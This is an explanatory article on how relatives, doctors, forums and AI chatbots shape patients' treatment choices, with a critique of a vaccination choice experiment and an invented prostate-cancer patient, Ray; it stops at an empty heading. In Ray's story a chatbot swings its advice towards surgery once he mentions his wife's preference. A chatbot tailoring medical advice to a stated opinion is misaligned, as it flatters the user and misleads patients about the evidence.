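# How family, doctors, online sources and AI chatbots influence patients' treatment decisions

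## Treatment decisions and the people who take part in them

A treatment decision is a choice among ways of dealing with an illness or the risk of one. The patient usually makes it with a doctor, but other people nearly always play some part. Partners and children come to the appointment, friends give advice, strangers describe their own operations online, and in recent years many patients have also asked an AI chatbot. Standard economic models leave out these social influences. Nouwens, Veldwijk and colleagues (2024), in *A socially interdependent choice framework for social influences in healthcare decision-making*, give that as one reason why such models predict patients' choices poorly.

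Other people can influence every part of a treatment decision. The options always include having no treatment or changing nothing. Each option has possible outcomes, such as a longer life, relief from pain or a lasting side effect, and each outcome has a probability. The patient's values determine how much these outcomes matter, so two people with the same disease and the same probabilities can sensibly choose differently. After choosing, the patient has to keep to the choice, sometimes for years.

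Elwyn, Frosch and Rollnick (2009) argue in *Dual equipoise shared decision making* that keeping to a treatment is a different problem from choosing one. They give the example of a 50-year-old lorry driver who has just learned that he has diabetes. His doctor has no doubt that he should lose weight, stop smoking and control his blood pressure. The driver does his best with the new tablets, but he knows plenty of other drivers who have smoked without much harm, and a beer with his friends is his escape from a dull routine. He has little left to decide medically, but his friends still affect what happens to him.

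### Preference-sensitive decisions

For some conditions one option is clearly best. A broken hip, for example, is very painful, doctors can diagnose it with near certainty, and everyone agrees that a surgeon should repair it. In a preference-sensitive decision, the patient has two or more medically reasonable options, and the best one depends on what the patient values. The Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Preference-sensitive care* describes the standard example, early breast cancer. Removing the whole breast and removing only the tumour give about the same chance of survival, but a woman who keeps her breast may need radiotherapy or chemotherapy and lives with the risk that the cancer will come back in the same place. The better choice for her depends on which outcome she would mind more, and clinical trials can't determine that.

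Elwyn and colleagues call this kind of balance between options equipoise. They add that a doctor and a patient can work through such a decision together only if both accept the balance, which many find hard because it means accepting that there is no right answer.

The line between the two kinds of decision is blurred. *How to integrate individual patient values and preferences in clinical practice guidelines?*, a research protocol, points out that one could call every decision preference-sensitive, since a patient can always choose to do nothing. It is more useful to ask how strongly the evidence favours one option and how much room that leaves for the patient's values.

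Treatment decisions often reflect the values of someone other than the patient. The Dartmouth Atlas Project, which maps differences in medical care across the United States, found that in 1992–93 surgeons spared the breast in 48% of older women with early breast cancer in Elyria, Ohio, but in fewer than 12% in Columbus, Ohio, and 1% in Rapid City, South Dakota. Women's wishes are unlikely to differ that much from city to city. A reporter who went to Rapid City found that one surgeon did nearly all the breast cancer operations there, believed strongly in removing the breast, and did not offer the alternative. Doctors' judgements also differed from patients' wishes in a Canadian study that the project cites, where only 14% of the people with knee pain whom doctors judged suitable for surgery wanted it.

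### Informed consent and shared decision-making

Informed consent is a patient's free agreement to a treatment, based on an understanding of what it involves. *Decision making and consent*, guidance from the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, requires doctors to have this agreement or some other valid authority before treating anyone. Since the *Montgomery* judgment of 2015, British law has also required doctors to take reasonable care that patients know, before they agree, of any material risks in the recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives, according to a summary by the law firm Browne Jacobson.

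In shared decision-making, doctor and patient choose a treatment together, using the doctor's knowledge of the evidence and the patient's values. This goes further than consent, which a patient can validly give to a treatment the doctor picked alone. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, says that having no treatment is always an option and that patients may change their minds at any time. It also says doctors should ask whether patients want family or friends involved and, if so, include them, because they can help patients explain what matters to them and remember what the doctor said. Many clinics use decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or programs that set out the options and help patients work out their preferences.

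### Social influence

The definition of social influence used here comes from INTERSOCIAL, a project at Erasmus University Rotterdam that is adding the influence of other people to models of patients' choices. After a meeting with experts from several fields, Nouwens and colleagues defined social influence broadly as the process by which other people, directly or indirectly, affect what an individual thinks, feels, prefers, does or chooses. This includes people who don't know the patient, such as a celebrity who endorses a vaccine.

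Psychologists have long divided social influence into two types, following *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955). Informational influence is accepting what someone else says as evidence about what is true. Normative influence is going along with what someone else expects, to win approval or avoid disapproval.

*Patient perspectives on factors influencing active surveillance adherence for low‐risk prostate cancer* quotes a man with prostate cancer whose decision illustrates informational influence. A colleague's prostate had swollen, and after a procedure the colleague had spent a month with a catheter. The man expected the same to happen to him and decided to have his own prostate removed first. (The colleague's trouble sounds more like a benign enlargement than cancer, so the evidence may not have applied to him.) *Key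 Determinants Influencing Treatment Decision-Making for and Adherence to Active Surveillance*, a review of 223 studies by Nasseri, Veldwijk and colleagues (2025), reports that some men whose doctors are monitoring a prostate cancer feel they have to defend this to relatives, who think the doctors are withholding treatment. If a man agrees to an operation to end those arguments, without believing that it will do him more good, he has yielded to normative influence.

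Deutsch and Gerard also showed that the wish to fit in can increase conformity. They asked students to match the length of a line to one of three others, after a panel of lights showed what three other participants had apparently answered. On 24 trials those answers were plainly wrong. Students taking part as individuals repeated the wrong answer about 6 times on average. The average rose to about 12 when students were told that they formed a group and that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, although the lines were no harder to judge. Of the 15 students in the group condition, 7 mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the others, while none of the 13 individuals did. These numbers are small, and judging lines is very different from choosing an operation. In another part of the experiment, students sat face to face, and those who wrote down their own answer before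 hearing the others made fewer than 3 such errors, compared with about 7 for those who did not. A patient who works out what matters to them before the family speaks may be partly protected in the same way.

The two types of influence usually occur together, as Deutsch and Gerard noted, and a wife's advice is often both. It still helps to tell them apart because their effects don't last equally long. Informational influence tends to change what a person privately believes, according to OpenTextBC's textbook chapter *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, and the change lasts. A patient who agrees to treatment only to please someone may stop taking a daily tablet when nobody is watching.

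A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which is software that learned to produce replies by training on a huge body of text. A chatbot is not a person, so on a strict reading it cannot exert social influence. But the definition of Nouwens and colleagues includes indirect influence, and people do influence the patient through a chatbot: they wrote the text it learned from, and the patient's question may reflect the opinion of a wife or a doctor. INTERSOCIAL covers only influences that researchers can trace to a single source, and excludes culture and education for that reason. A chatbot's answer has no single author either, but to the patient the chatbot is one identifiable adviser that answers when asked, so it makes sense to compare it with the others.

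### What makes an influence good or bad for the patient

Two questions help to judge an influence on a treatment decision: does it bring the choice closer to the evidence and the patient's own values, and does it leave the patient able to refuse?

The colleague with the catheter probably fails the test of fit, though he put no pressure on anyone. Consent depends on the test of freedom. The GMC accepts that many things influence patients, but warns that a patient who cannot decide freely cannot consent. It lists partners, relatives, carers, employers and insurers as possible sources of pressure, along with patients' own beliefs about what society expects of them.

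Family pressure can be hard for doctors to recognise. Clinical Services Journal's *Navigating the consent minefield* recounts a legal case in which a pregnant 20-year-old needed blood transfusions after a car accident. She raised no objection when she arrived at the hospital, but refused after spending time with her mother, a practising Jehovah's Witness. Her doctors could not have told from her words alone whether the visit had brought her back to her own faith or she felt unable to contradict her mother, in which case the decision was not her own.

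The tests can conflict, because pressure sometimes pushes people towards the choice that suits them best. A husband who goes for his check-ups only because his wife keeps insisting may be better off but less free. Protecting a patient's freedom can also lead to a worse choice. The sociologist Rapley (2013), in *The Social Life of Decisions*, describes a video of an elderly woman discussing medicines to prevent a stroke with her GP. Her daughter keeps rephrasing the GP's questions so that her mother can follow them, and the GP tells the daughter that he wants her mother's views, not hers. Rapley considers this a mistake, since the daughter was making her mother more able to choose. The GP's instinct still has some merit, because help and interference can be hard for a doctor to tell apart, and the GMC tells doctors who suspect pressure to make sure they can talk to the patient alone.

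Where the tests conflict over a refusal, British guidance puts freedom first. An adult who has capacity, meaning the ability to make the decision, may refuse a treatment that would clearly help, and nobody else can decide for them. Patients cannot demand a treatment, however, because the GMC tells doctors not to go ahead with one they think will not serve the patient's needs. Fit is also the harder test to apply. *What is a good medical decision?* (Hamilton, Lillie and colleagues, 2016) reports that researchers and clinicians have reached no consensus on what defines a good decision or how to evaluate one. Evidence and values can also conflict, as when a patient knows that an operation is unlikely to lengthen his life but cannot bear to leave a cancer in his body.

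### An invented patient

Ray is an invented patient in a common situation. He is 66, and a biopsy has found low-risk prostate cancer. The cancer is the lowest grade and shows no sign of growth beyond the prostate. His blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate makes, is below 10 nanograms per millilitre. He has ruled out radiotherapy, so his remaining options are surgery to remove the prostate or monitoring, which urologists call active surveillance. Under active surveillance, he would have regular PSA tests, scans and repeat biopsies, and would be treated only if the cancer progressed.

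The best randomised comparison is the British ProtecT trial, which assigned 1,643 men with localised prostate cancer to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy between 2001 and 2009. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported deaths and the spread of the cancer after a median of 15 years. Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues reported the side effects in *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment*.

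| Outcome in ProtecT | Assigned to monitoring | Assigned to surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer (median 15 years) | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Cancer spread (median 15 years) | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| Wore pads for leaking urine (years 7 to 12) | 9–11% | 18–24% |
| Had erections firm enough for intercourse (year 7) | 30% | 18% |

The difference in deaths is small enough to be chance, but the difference in spread is harder to dismiss. So are the leakage and lost erections caused by surgery, although by year 12 few men in any group still had firm erections. Monitoring often only postponed treatment, as 61% of the men assigned to it eventually had surgery or radiotherapy. One result relevant to Ray's age is that among men of 65 and over, those in the monitoring group had a higher risk of dying of prostate cancer than those in the treatment groups. But only 45 men in the trial died of the disease,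 so this result is a weak basis for a decision.

Ray's prospects are probably better than the table suggests. More than a third of the men in ProtecT had intermediate or high-risk cancer, and their doctors relied mainly on PSA tests, without the scans that now guide biopsies. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (Rodríguez-Parras, Román-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent North American study of 2,155 carefully monitored men. Within ten years, the cancer had spread in an estimated 1.4% of them, and an estimated 0.1% had died of it. Results may be worse in everyday care. Among 21,282 men in Ontario, deaths from prostate cancer were about one percentage point higher with surveillance than with immediate treatment, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Rodríguez-Parras and colleagues conclude that surveillance is the preferred first strategy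 for suitable men with low-risk disease. The evidence therefore favours monitoring more than it favours either option in early breast cancer, but Ray's values could still decide his choice.

If he chooses monitoring, he will have to decide repeatedly whether to continue. According to Nasseri and colleagues, about half of men stop monitoring within five years, many because the cancer has progressed and some because of anxiety or pressure from their families.

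Ray is deciding whether to have his tumour removed or monitored. His wife sleeps badly and wants it removed. His brother, who had the operation four years ago and still wears pads, advises against it. The urologist recommends monitoring but would operate if Ray asked. On the forum Ray reads at night, the longest threads come from men whose cancer spread while their doctors were monitoring it. He has also asked a chatbot twice. When he asked what most men in his position do, the answer favoured monitoring. When he later mentioned that his wife thinks surgery is the only safe course, the answer was much more favourable to surgery.

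## How the strength of social influence is measured

Comparing a wife's influence with a doctor's requires measuring both on the same scale. The easiest method is to ask patients whose opinion mattered to them. More ambitiously, some health economists have tried adding other people's influence to the equations that predict what a patient will choose.

### Why standard models leave other people out

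Health economists often study choices with a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people choose repeatedly between described options. Each option has several features, such as the chance of a cure, a side effect or a cost, which researchers vary from one question to the next. The answers show how much of one feature people will give up to get more of another. *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics* (Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues, 2025) reviews 1,279 papers from 2018 to 2023 that used the method, and calls it the most common way of quantifying preferences in health.

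The statistical model behind these surveys assumes that a person assigns a value, called utility, to each option and tends to choose the option with the highest utility. In their protocol for INTERSOCIAL, Nouwens and colleagues attribute the model's omission of other people to standard economic theory, which treats the decision maker as a rational individual pursuing their own interest. The omission is probably also practical, because researchers can vary the side effects of an imaginary drug but cannot change who a respondent's spouse is.

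Leaving social influence out of a model can produce misleading results. Suppose that many women refuse a drug because their husbands distrust it. Researchers whose model omits the husbands' views will attribute the refusals to some feature of the drug, or to a general dislike of it. A health service that improved the drug on the basis of those results would gain little.

The INTERSOCIAL project, funded by the Dutch Research Council from 2022 to 2026, aims to measure how strongly other people influence healthcare choices. Its web page at ERIM, Erasmus University's management research institute, is titled *Towards Accurate Prediction of Healthcare Choices* and sets out three phases: developing a theory of how other people affect a choice, developing a way to measure their influence, and running tests in four areas of medicine. For the theory, the team planned two focus groups and 40 interviews,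 half with patients and half with health professionals, about flu vaccination, prostate cancer treatment, joint replacement and where to give birth. Each patient would show how strongly different people influenced them by placing those people on a diagram of concentric circles, with the patient in the middle. Nouwens and colleagues warn that people often don't realise how much others influence them, so the team first reviewed earlier studies to find questions that might help patients remember. The Erasmus School of Health Policy & Management also lists a 2025 article by four team members, *Exploring social influences on healthcare user decision-making*.

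### Who influences patients, and at what point

*Sources and processes of social influence on health-related choices* (Pilli, Veldwijk and colleagues, 2024) is the widest survey of earlier studies in the field. It covers 208 of the 9,036 articles screened. In these studies, the people who influenced patients were mainly relatives, friends, specialists and general practitioners (GPs).

The review also classifies what patients receive from these people. Prescriptions (being told what to do) and information were the most common, followed by practical help and emotional support. Experts and social norms mostly supplied prescriptions and information, while practical help and emotional support came from close one-to-one relationships. Patients looked to friends, coworkers and other patients for norms. Ray's urologist gives him information and a recommendation. His wife also gives him a prescription,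 but she would drive him home from hospital too, and a model that includes only her recommendation would miss that part of her influence.

Other people most often affected which options the patient evaluated, and less often how the patient compared them or which goals the patient pursued. A conference summary of the review, *Social Influence on Patient Choices*, gives examples such as a patient dropping an option that would interfere with their social life, or one for which they would have no support. The surgeon in Rapid City who did not offer breast-conserving surgery narrowed his patients' options before they could compare them. If someone talked Ray out of radiotherapy, a survey that offered him only surgery and monitoring would not detect that person's influence.

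These results show how often an influence appeared in the literature, which is a poor guide to its strength. Researchers may write often about GPs because they are easy to study. The protocol also limited the search to people in Western countries deciding about their own health, so the review has little bearing on places where families commonly decide together or on parents choosing for a child.

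### An experiment with 604 pregnant women

The best-known attempt to quantify each adviser's influence is *Identifying the impact of social influences in health-related discrete choice experiments* (De Bekker-Grob, Howard and Swait, 2022), which surveyed 604 pregnant women in Australia about vaccinating their babies in the first year of life. The team chose childhood vaccination because it expected strong social norms there, which make influence easier to detect but also make the results harder to apply to other decisions.

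Each woman answered 12 questions, each asking her to choose between the full recommended schedule, a schedule that delayed or split some vaccines, and no vaccination. The recommended schedule always meant nine injections in four visits, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the child would catch a preventable disease, and a 20 in 100 chance of minor side effects. Without vaccination, the chance of disease was 12 in 1,000, there were no side effects, the child could not enrol in formal childcare, and the parents lost their family assistance payments. Only the delayed schedule changed from question to question. Its chance of disease, for example, varied between 2 and 11 in 1,000.

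The survey then asked about up to ten key influencers, people whose perceived advice goes into the model. They were the woman's partner, mother and father, a friend with children and one without, her usual GP, another health professional, her pharmacist, a schoolteacher and a member of the clergy. For each of these people she had in her life, she divided 100 points among the three schedules according to how likely she thought that person was to recommend each. The survey also measured how much she knew about vaccination and how susceptible she was to other people's influence on her health.

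De Bekker-Grob and colleagues combined all this in one formula. For each schedule:

> utility = sum of (feature weight × feature) + sum of (adviser weight × ln(support))

Support is the adviser's share of the 100 points, so 90 points count as 0.9, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first sum is the ordinary model, and the second adds the other people. An adviser's weight varies from woman to woman:

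> adviser weight = base weight + (knowledge term × her knowledge) + (susceptibility term × her susceptibility)

A friend with children had less effect on women who knew more about vaccination and more effect on women who were more susceptible to influence.

When the team fitted the model to all the women together, the partner's base weight was 0.2231. To see what this means, take a woman choosing between just two schedules and set the knowledge and susceptibility terms to zero. If she thinks her partner is equally likely to recommend either, the two logarithms are equal and his opinion makes no difference. If she thinks the balance is 90 to 10, he adds this much to the advantage of the schedule he favours:

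> 0.2231 × (ln 0.9 − ln 0.1) = 0.2231 × ln 9 ≈ 0.49

In a model of this type, a utility difference of 0.49 multiplies the odds of choosing an option by e^0.49, or about 1.63. A woman who was otherwise undecided would choose her partner's favourite 62% of the time, and one who was already 80% likely to choose it would become 87% likely.

Because of the logarithm, small differences near the ends of the scale have a large effect on the result. Moving the partner's opinion from 90/10 to 99/1 multiplies the odds by a further 1.71, which is more than the effect of moving it from 50/50 to 90/10. Few people can judge their partner's opinion that finely. If a woman gives an option no points, the analyst has to replace the zero with a small number, because zero has no logarithm. The partner's total effect is to multiply the odds by about 2.8 if zero is counted as one point, or about 4.7 if it is counted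 as a tenth of a point.

Several advisers together have a larger effect than one, because their contributions to utility add up, which multiplies their effects on the odds. If the partner and a friend with children both move from 50/50 to 90/10, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.4. De Bekker-Grob and colleagues report that, apart from the partner, no single adviser's support changed the appeal of the recommended schedule much, but that agreement among many of them raised its odds substantially. They call this the value of social consensus. However, the model treats each adviser's effect as independent, so its consensus effect is only the separate effects combined. It cannot show whether unanimous advice has an additional effect, or whether the fifth person to give the same advice matters less than the first.

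### Was the choice almost completely social?

De Bekker-Grob and colleagues conclude that the women's decision was "essentially almost completely socially driven". They therefore advise policymakers to win over partners and mothers rather than, say, reduce the number of clinic visits. They call the result unusual, because in theory an option's features should drive the choice. Their evidence is weaker than "almost completely" suggests.

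Most of the women (78%) chose the recommended schedule in all 12 questions. Fewer than 3% always chose one of the others, and 117 women (19%) switched between options. The recommended schedule was the same in every question, so the survey could not show what would have made the 78% give it up. That schedule also always had the lowest chance of disease and never meant that the family lost childcare or payments. A woman who ignored everybody's opinion and cared only about protecting her child from disease would have given the same answers as the 78%.

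The study also relies on how well the model fitted the answers. The fit was 0.825, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing at random among the three schedules and 1 is perfect. But a high score is easy to reach when so many people choose the same schedule. If the women who switched chose the recommended schedule about half the time, a model based only on each schedule's overall popularity would score around 0.6. The 0.825 also reflects the features and advisers together, so it does not measure the advisers' contribution alone.

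For their main results, the team split the sample into two classes according to the women's scores on a World Health Organization scale of vaccine hesitancy. The accepting class made up 89% of the sample and the hesitant class 11%. These are the base weights of some of the advisers:

| Adviser | All women together | Accepting class | Hesitant class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
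| Mother | 0.00 | 0.17 | 3.05 |
| Father | 0.05 | −0.01 | −3.29 |
| Friend with children | 0.18 | 0.13 | −0.82 |
| Usual GP | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.71 |
| Pharmacist | 0.08 | 0.05 | 4.94 |
| Clergy | 0.15 | 0.45 | −8.58 |

In the accepting class, which contains nine in ten of the women, the partner's weight is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, it means that a move from 50/50 to 90/10 would raise an option's odds by a factor of only about 1.2. The chance of a preventable disease did have a statistically significant weight. Raising that chance from 1 to 12 in 1,000, the difference between full vaccination and none, divides an option's odds by about 3.6. The risk of disease therefore seems to have mattered more to these women than the partner did.

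The weights in the hesitant class are too large to believe. By the same calculation as before, a pharmacist who moved from 50/50 to 90/10 would multiply the odds of the favoured schedule by about 50,000, and a priest who did so would divide them by about 150 million. The knowledge terms in this class are even larger and mostly have the opposite sign, so for many women they would cancel part of these effects. Weights this large usually mean that a model has too many weights for its data. The class amounts to about 66 women, and the model estimates about 50 weights for it. The weights are also harder to estimate when advisers tend to agree. If a woman's mother and father nearly always favour the same schedule, the data hardly distinguish their effects, and the estimation can give one parent a large positive weight and the other a large negative one that almost cancels it. On average, the women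 thought every type of adviser was at least 80% likely to recommend the official schedule, so there was little disagreement that could help separate the advisers' effects.

This also casts doubt on the ranking of the advisers. De Bekker-Grob and colleagues ranked the partner first "by far", then the woman's mother, then friends with children. Their ranking averages over both classes and includes the knowledge and susceptibility terms. Among hesitant women, the partner's knowledge term is very large and, unusually, has the same sign as the base weight. Much of the partner's lead therefore probably comes from this class, which has the least reliable estimates.

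The GP's negative weight is hard to take literally. It implies that a woman with zero scores for knowledge and susceptibility would be less likely to choose a schedule if she thought her GP favoured it. The weight rises with knowledge and eventually turns positive, and the base weight is not distinguishable from zero in either class. Some hesitant women may react against their doctors, but 97% of the women who had a usual GP regarded the GP as a source of health information, a higher share than for any other adviser. It would be odd if they mostly did the opposite of what they learned there. It is more likely that nearly all the women assumed their GP would recommend the official schedule, which left the model almost no variation from which to estimate a GP's effect.

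Even with better data, the women's choices could match the support they perceived from advisers without anyone having influenced them. The researchers set the features of the delayed schedule themselves, so a link between those features and the women's choices is evidence of cause. For the advisers' opinions, however, they relied on what the women believed those opinions to be. A woman who is keen on vaccination may assume that her friends are too, may have chosen friends who think as she does, or may have persuaded her partner herself. Similarly, if Ray gave his wife 90 points for surgery, that might reflect what she has said to him, or it might partly reflect his own fear of leaving the cancer alone.

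INTERSOCIAL's main aim is accurate prediction, and a woman's beliefs about her partner's opinion may predict her choice well whatever the reason. For advice to policymakers, the reason matters, because a campaign aimed at partners will raise vaccination only if partners really change women's minds. Other researchers can download the survey data from the Erasmus Choice Modelling Centre's *Datasets* page to check how much including the advisers improves a model that has only the features, and whether the partner still ranks first without the hesitant class.

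The study establishes only that knowing what a woman believes other people would recommend may help predict her choice, and that a model that ignores those beliefs may attribute their effects to other factors. The answers were also hypothetical. People tend to overstate preferences that make them look socially responsible, according to *How are patient inputs considered in HTA?*, an analysis of how NICE appraised treatments for very rare diseases. Wanting to vaccinate a baby is plausibly one such preference.

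The vaccination survey gave every woman the same three schedules, so it could not measure social influence on which options a person considers, the kind of influence Pilli and colleagues found most often. INTERSOCIAL's newer models address this limitation. In *Novel Models Accounting for Social Interactions on Individual Choice Behavior* (2024), Pilli, Bliemer and colleagues propose two types of model. In one, people copy what others do or recommend. In the other, people weigh their own tastes against social influences when deciding which options are available or acceptable to them. The models were still theoretical in 2024, and the team was urging researchers to test them on real health decisions.

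### Asking patients who influenced them

A simpler method is to ask people directly. The vaccination survey also asked each woman how important each person's view was to her decision. The partner again came first, but the second and third places differed from those in the model. De Bekker-Grob and colleagues consider this reasonable agreement between the methods. It gives some support to the partner's first place, though both results come from the same women answering the same survey.

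Measurements of social influence depend heavily on how researchers word and score their questions. In a Dutch study of a new immunisation against RSV, a virus that can make babies seriously ill, expectant mothers divided 100 points among the people and sources that had most influenced their decision. *Boosting RSV Immunization Uptake in The Netherlands* (2025) reports that 46% of all the points went to the women themselves and their partners, 12% to their social circle, mainly parents and grandparents, and 8% to scientific evidence. Because the first category combines the woman with her partner, the result does not separate the partner's influence from her own judgement. The score for scientific evidence also understates its influence. Some women explained that they valued it but relied on health professionals to interpret it, so evidence that reached them through a midwife counted as the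 midwife's influence.

Scoring can also hide an influence. *Health information-seeking behavior among users of traditional, complementary and integrative medicine (TCIM)*, a survey, asked people how strongly various things influenced their treatment decisions, from 1 for no influence to 5 for a very strong one. The researchers counted answers of 1, 2 and 3 as no influence. This put people who felt moderately influenced by a friend's experience in the same group as people who felt it had no influence on them.

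People may also be wrong about what influenced them. A consultation is easier to remember than a remark over dinner, and crediting a doctor is more respectable than crediting a neighbour. Normative influence is especially likely to go unreported, since reporting it means admitting that one wanted approval. *Enabling and disabling behaviors in the social environment*, a Dutch study of physical activity in older people, describes questionnaires that ask how far people wait for their friends' approval before doing something for their health, and separately how often they gather information from friends and family. These questions roughly match the normative and informational types, but the answers still depend on people knowing what influenced them. The formula in the vaccination experiment does not separate the two types, because a woman who trusts her partner's judgement and one who dreads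 an argument with him can have the same weight.

Another approach is to study recordings of consultations. *‘My cousin said to me . . .’* (2023) looked at how patients bring other people into the discussion in 42 consultations with GPs in England, and describes this as a way for patients to gain influence over the decision. This makes it harder to measure social influence by counting who was mentioned. A patient who tells the GP about a cousin's experience with a drug may have got the idea from the cousin, or may have already wanted the drug and be using the cousin as an argument. Recordings capture what people say in the consultation, which surveys do not, but they leave out everything that happened beforehand.

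Self-reports can still include details that a table of weights leaves out, such as who came to the appointment, who refused to discuss an option and how a quarrel ended. Patients can also report pressure, which bears on whether they were free to refuse. But they cannot reliably report what they would have chosen if the other person had said something else or kept quiet, so self-reports are not a reliable way to tell whether that person's influence caused the choice.

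To find out whether advice changes patients' choices, researchers have to vary the advice themselves, ideally at random, as some have done with doctors' recommendations. A choice experiment could include the partner's advice as one of the features, so that the partner favours surgery in some questions and monitoring in others. This would show whether the advice affects the choice, but respondents would be reacting to an imaginary partner, whose disapproval has no consequences for them. Researchers can also interview the real partner, which would at least show whether the patient has understood the partner's opinion correctly. De Bekker-Grob and colleagues recommend exploring this, and cite a study of car buying in which one member of a household was a poor guide to what the whole household preferred.

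Chatbot advice is in some ways easier to study than a spouse's, because it is usually available in writing and researchers need not rely on the patient's impression of it. They can also assign different chatbot answers to people at random, which they can't do with a spouse's advice.

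## Family and friends

Relatives take part in most decisions about cancer treatment, but they rarely make the decisions themselves. In *The role of families in decisions regarding cancer treatments*, Hobbs, Landrum and colleagues (2015) analysed telephone interviews with 5,284 Americans diagnosed with lung or bowel cancer a few months earlier. Each patient picked one of five statements about their family's role. Only 80 patients (1.5%) said their family had made the decisions. Of the other patients, 49% had decided equally with their family, 22% had decided after considering their family's opinion, and 29% had decided with little or no family input.

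People who only imagine being ill expect to be more independent. In *Determinants of Preferences for Family Involvement in Medical Decision Making*, Yakhlaf and colleagues (2026) gave 1,175 people in Belgium short descriptions of illnesses and asked how much they would want relatives involved. The Belgian figures below come from a summary by Omnicuris, an education site for doctors. The American row uses regrouped answers from Hobbs and colleagues.

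| Group and illness | Patient decides | Patient and family decide together | Family decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, imagined mild depression | 81.0% | 17.6% | 1.4% |
| Belgium, imagined skin cancer | 77.4% | 21.4% | 1.2% |
| Belgium, imagined severe depression | 70.9% | 26.4% | 2.7% |
| United States, actual lung or bowel cancer | 49.8% | 48.7% | 1.5% |

The two surveys differ in country, illness and wording, so the gap between them doesn't reliably measure how illness changes people. But the Belgian answers suggest a change in the same direction, since more people wanted to share the decision when the imagined depression was severe. People living with a partner wanted more family involvement, and people with more education wanted less.

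The American survey probably underestimates how often families decide. Hobbs and colleagues left out patients who had died or were too ill for the full interview, whose relatives are most likely to have made the decisions. Only about half of the people approached took part. The survey also asked a single question about the family as a whole, so it cannot show what individual relatives did.

### Finding and passing on information

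Relatives often influence a decision before the patient has met a specialist. Park, Kang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 patients, 15 relatives, 10 doctors and 6 nurses in South Korea for *Family roles and limitations as mediators in medical communication for cancer patients*. Relatives, especially adult children, looked up symptoms, worked out which hospital department to approach and booked the appointment. One daughter, who worked at a university hospital, found that her father had left a consultation without realising he had pancreatic cancer, and she had to explain it to him. Another patient was too upset to follow what her doctors said, so she asked her husband to listen for her and record the important conversations.

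Families can be a main source of information about treatment without making the decision. *Decision regret related to urinary diversion choices after cystectomy* surveyed 112 people in China whose surgeons had removed their bladders and given them a new way to pass urine. Of these patients, 48% had learned about the possible operations from their family and 46% from a doctor, but the family had made the choice in only 9% of cases, compared with 40% for the doctor and 46% for the patient. Information from relatives may even make patients more independent. In interviews for *Shared decision-making experiences regarding urinary diversion among Chinese patients*, patients whose relatives or friends had briefed them were more confident about taking part in the decision.

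Friends mostly contribute experience. In *Understanding health decision making*, a study of men with prostate cancer, 42% had used friends or co-workers as a source of information. About half of those, or a little over a fifth of all the men, said this had influenced their decision. Those who had consulted friends felt better prepared a month later, although men who ask around may be better prepared anyway. The study suggests that patients turn to people they can identify with. Ray's brother fits this description, and he can tell Ray more about living with pads than the urologist can, but not how likely Ray is to need them.

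Relatives can pass on wrong information, and the resulting delay can be harmful. Datta, Ghose and colleagues (2022), in *Journeys*, interviewed 100 cancer patients and 48 caregivers at a cancer hospital in Kolkata, India. A patient with cancer of the larynx had received "all sorts of suggestions" from other people and took Ayurvedic (traditional Indian) medicines for a month. The patient's father accepted that surgery was necessary only after the medicines failed. But other people's advice also sped treatment up. A woman whose nipple had turned inward had no other women at home to tell, so she showed a neighbour, who said that a doctor had to see it immediately.

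Some relatives keep information from the patient. One of the Korean doctors was about to tell a woman in a wheelchair that her pancreatic cancer was terminal when the relative beside her crossed their arms in an X to stop the conversation. Another patient, waiting for a bone marrow test result, later found out that the doctor had already given it to the family. Relatives usually withhold information to spare the patient a shock, but doing so also takes the decision away from the patient, because someone who doesn't know their illness is terminal cannot weigh another round of chemotherapy against time at home.

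### Speaking for the patient

At the appointment, a relative can remind the patient of a question, describe how things have been at home, or tell the doctor what the patient cares about. This helps most when the patient is frail or overwhelmed. It also suits the staff. A Korean doctor told Park and colleagues that it was much more comfortable to have a caregiver there to summarise when the patient was elderly. A nurse said that she usually contacted the caregivers first for patients from their mid-60s, and that most patients preferred this. But once the doctor and the relative are used to talking to each other, the patient may find it hard to rejoin the conversation. Another doctor described sons who told their mothers to be quiet and then asked for the surgery to be scheduled.

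Patients who bring someone to an appointment may choose different treatment from those who come alone. Sarah Hawley of the University of Michigan led a survey of 1,651 women with early breast cancer in Detroit and Los Angeles (HealthDay). More than 70% had brought someone to the appointment with the surgeon, and these women were more likely to have the whole breast removed than women who came alone (Medical Xpress, 2009). The companions may have feared leaving any cancer behind, or women who already expected the bigger operation may have been more likely to want company.

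Relatives who aren't at a consultation can still play a part in it, because patients quote them. *'My cousin said to me . . .' Patients' use of third-party references* (Lian, Nettleton and colleagues, 2023) found that in 24 of 42 English GP consultations, the patient cited an outside source, such as a relative, friend, pharmacist or magazine, while discussing treatment. Patients did this more often to argue against a treatment than for one, and their objections were frequently about the side effects of blood pressure or cholesterol drugs. The researchers chose consultations with active patients, so the habit is probably less common in general practice as a whole.

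Lian and colleagues argue that quoting someone else lets patients disagree without challenging the doctor's expertise. A woman in her early seventies told her GP that, according to her cousin, people with signs of asthma should not take beta blockers, a type of heart drug. She had not refused the drug, but the GP took the remark as an objection and offered to send her back to the doctor who had prescribed it. The cousin's warning had some basis, since beta blockers can narrow the airways of people with asthma. In another consultation, a man doubted that naproxen, an anti-inflammatory drug, would help his back, because his wife had taken it for months and still had a frozen shoulder. Her experience was weak evidence about how the drug would affect his back. He agreed to try it after the GP explained what it does.

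In all but one case the GPs recognised these remarks as arguments. They didn't necessarily give way, and most final decisions seem to have been made on medical grounds. A woman whose friend had suggested thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, got the drug only after her blood tests came back abnormal. So quoting a relative can improve a decision even if the relative is wrong, because it gives the doctor a specific worry to answer. Ray quoted his wife to the chatbot in much the same way.

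### Persuasion and pressure

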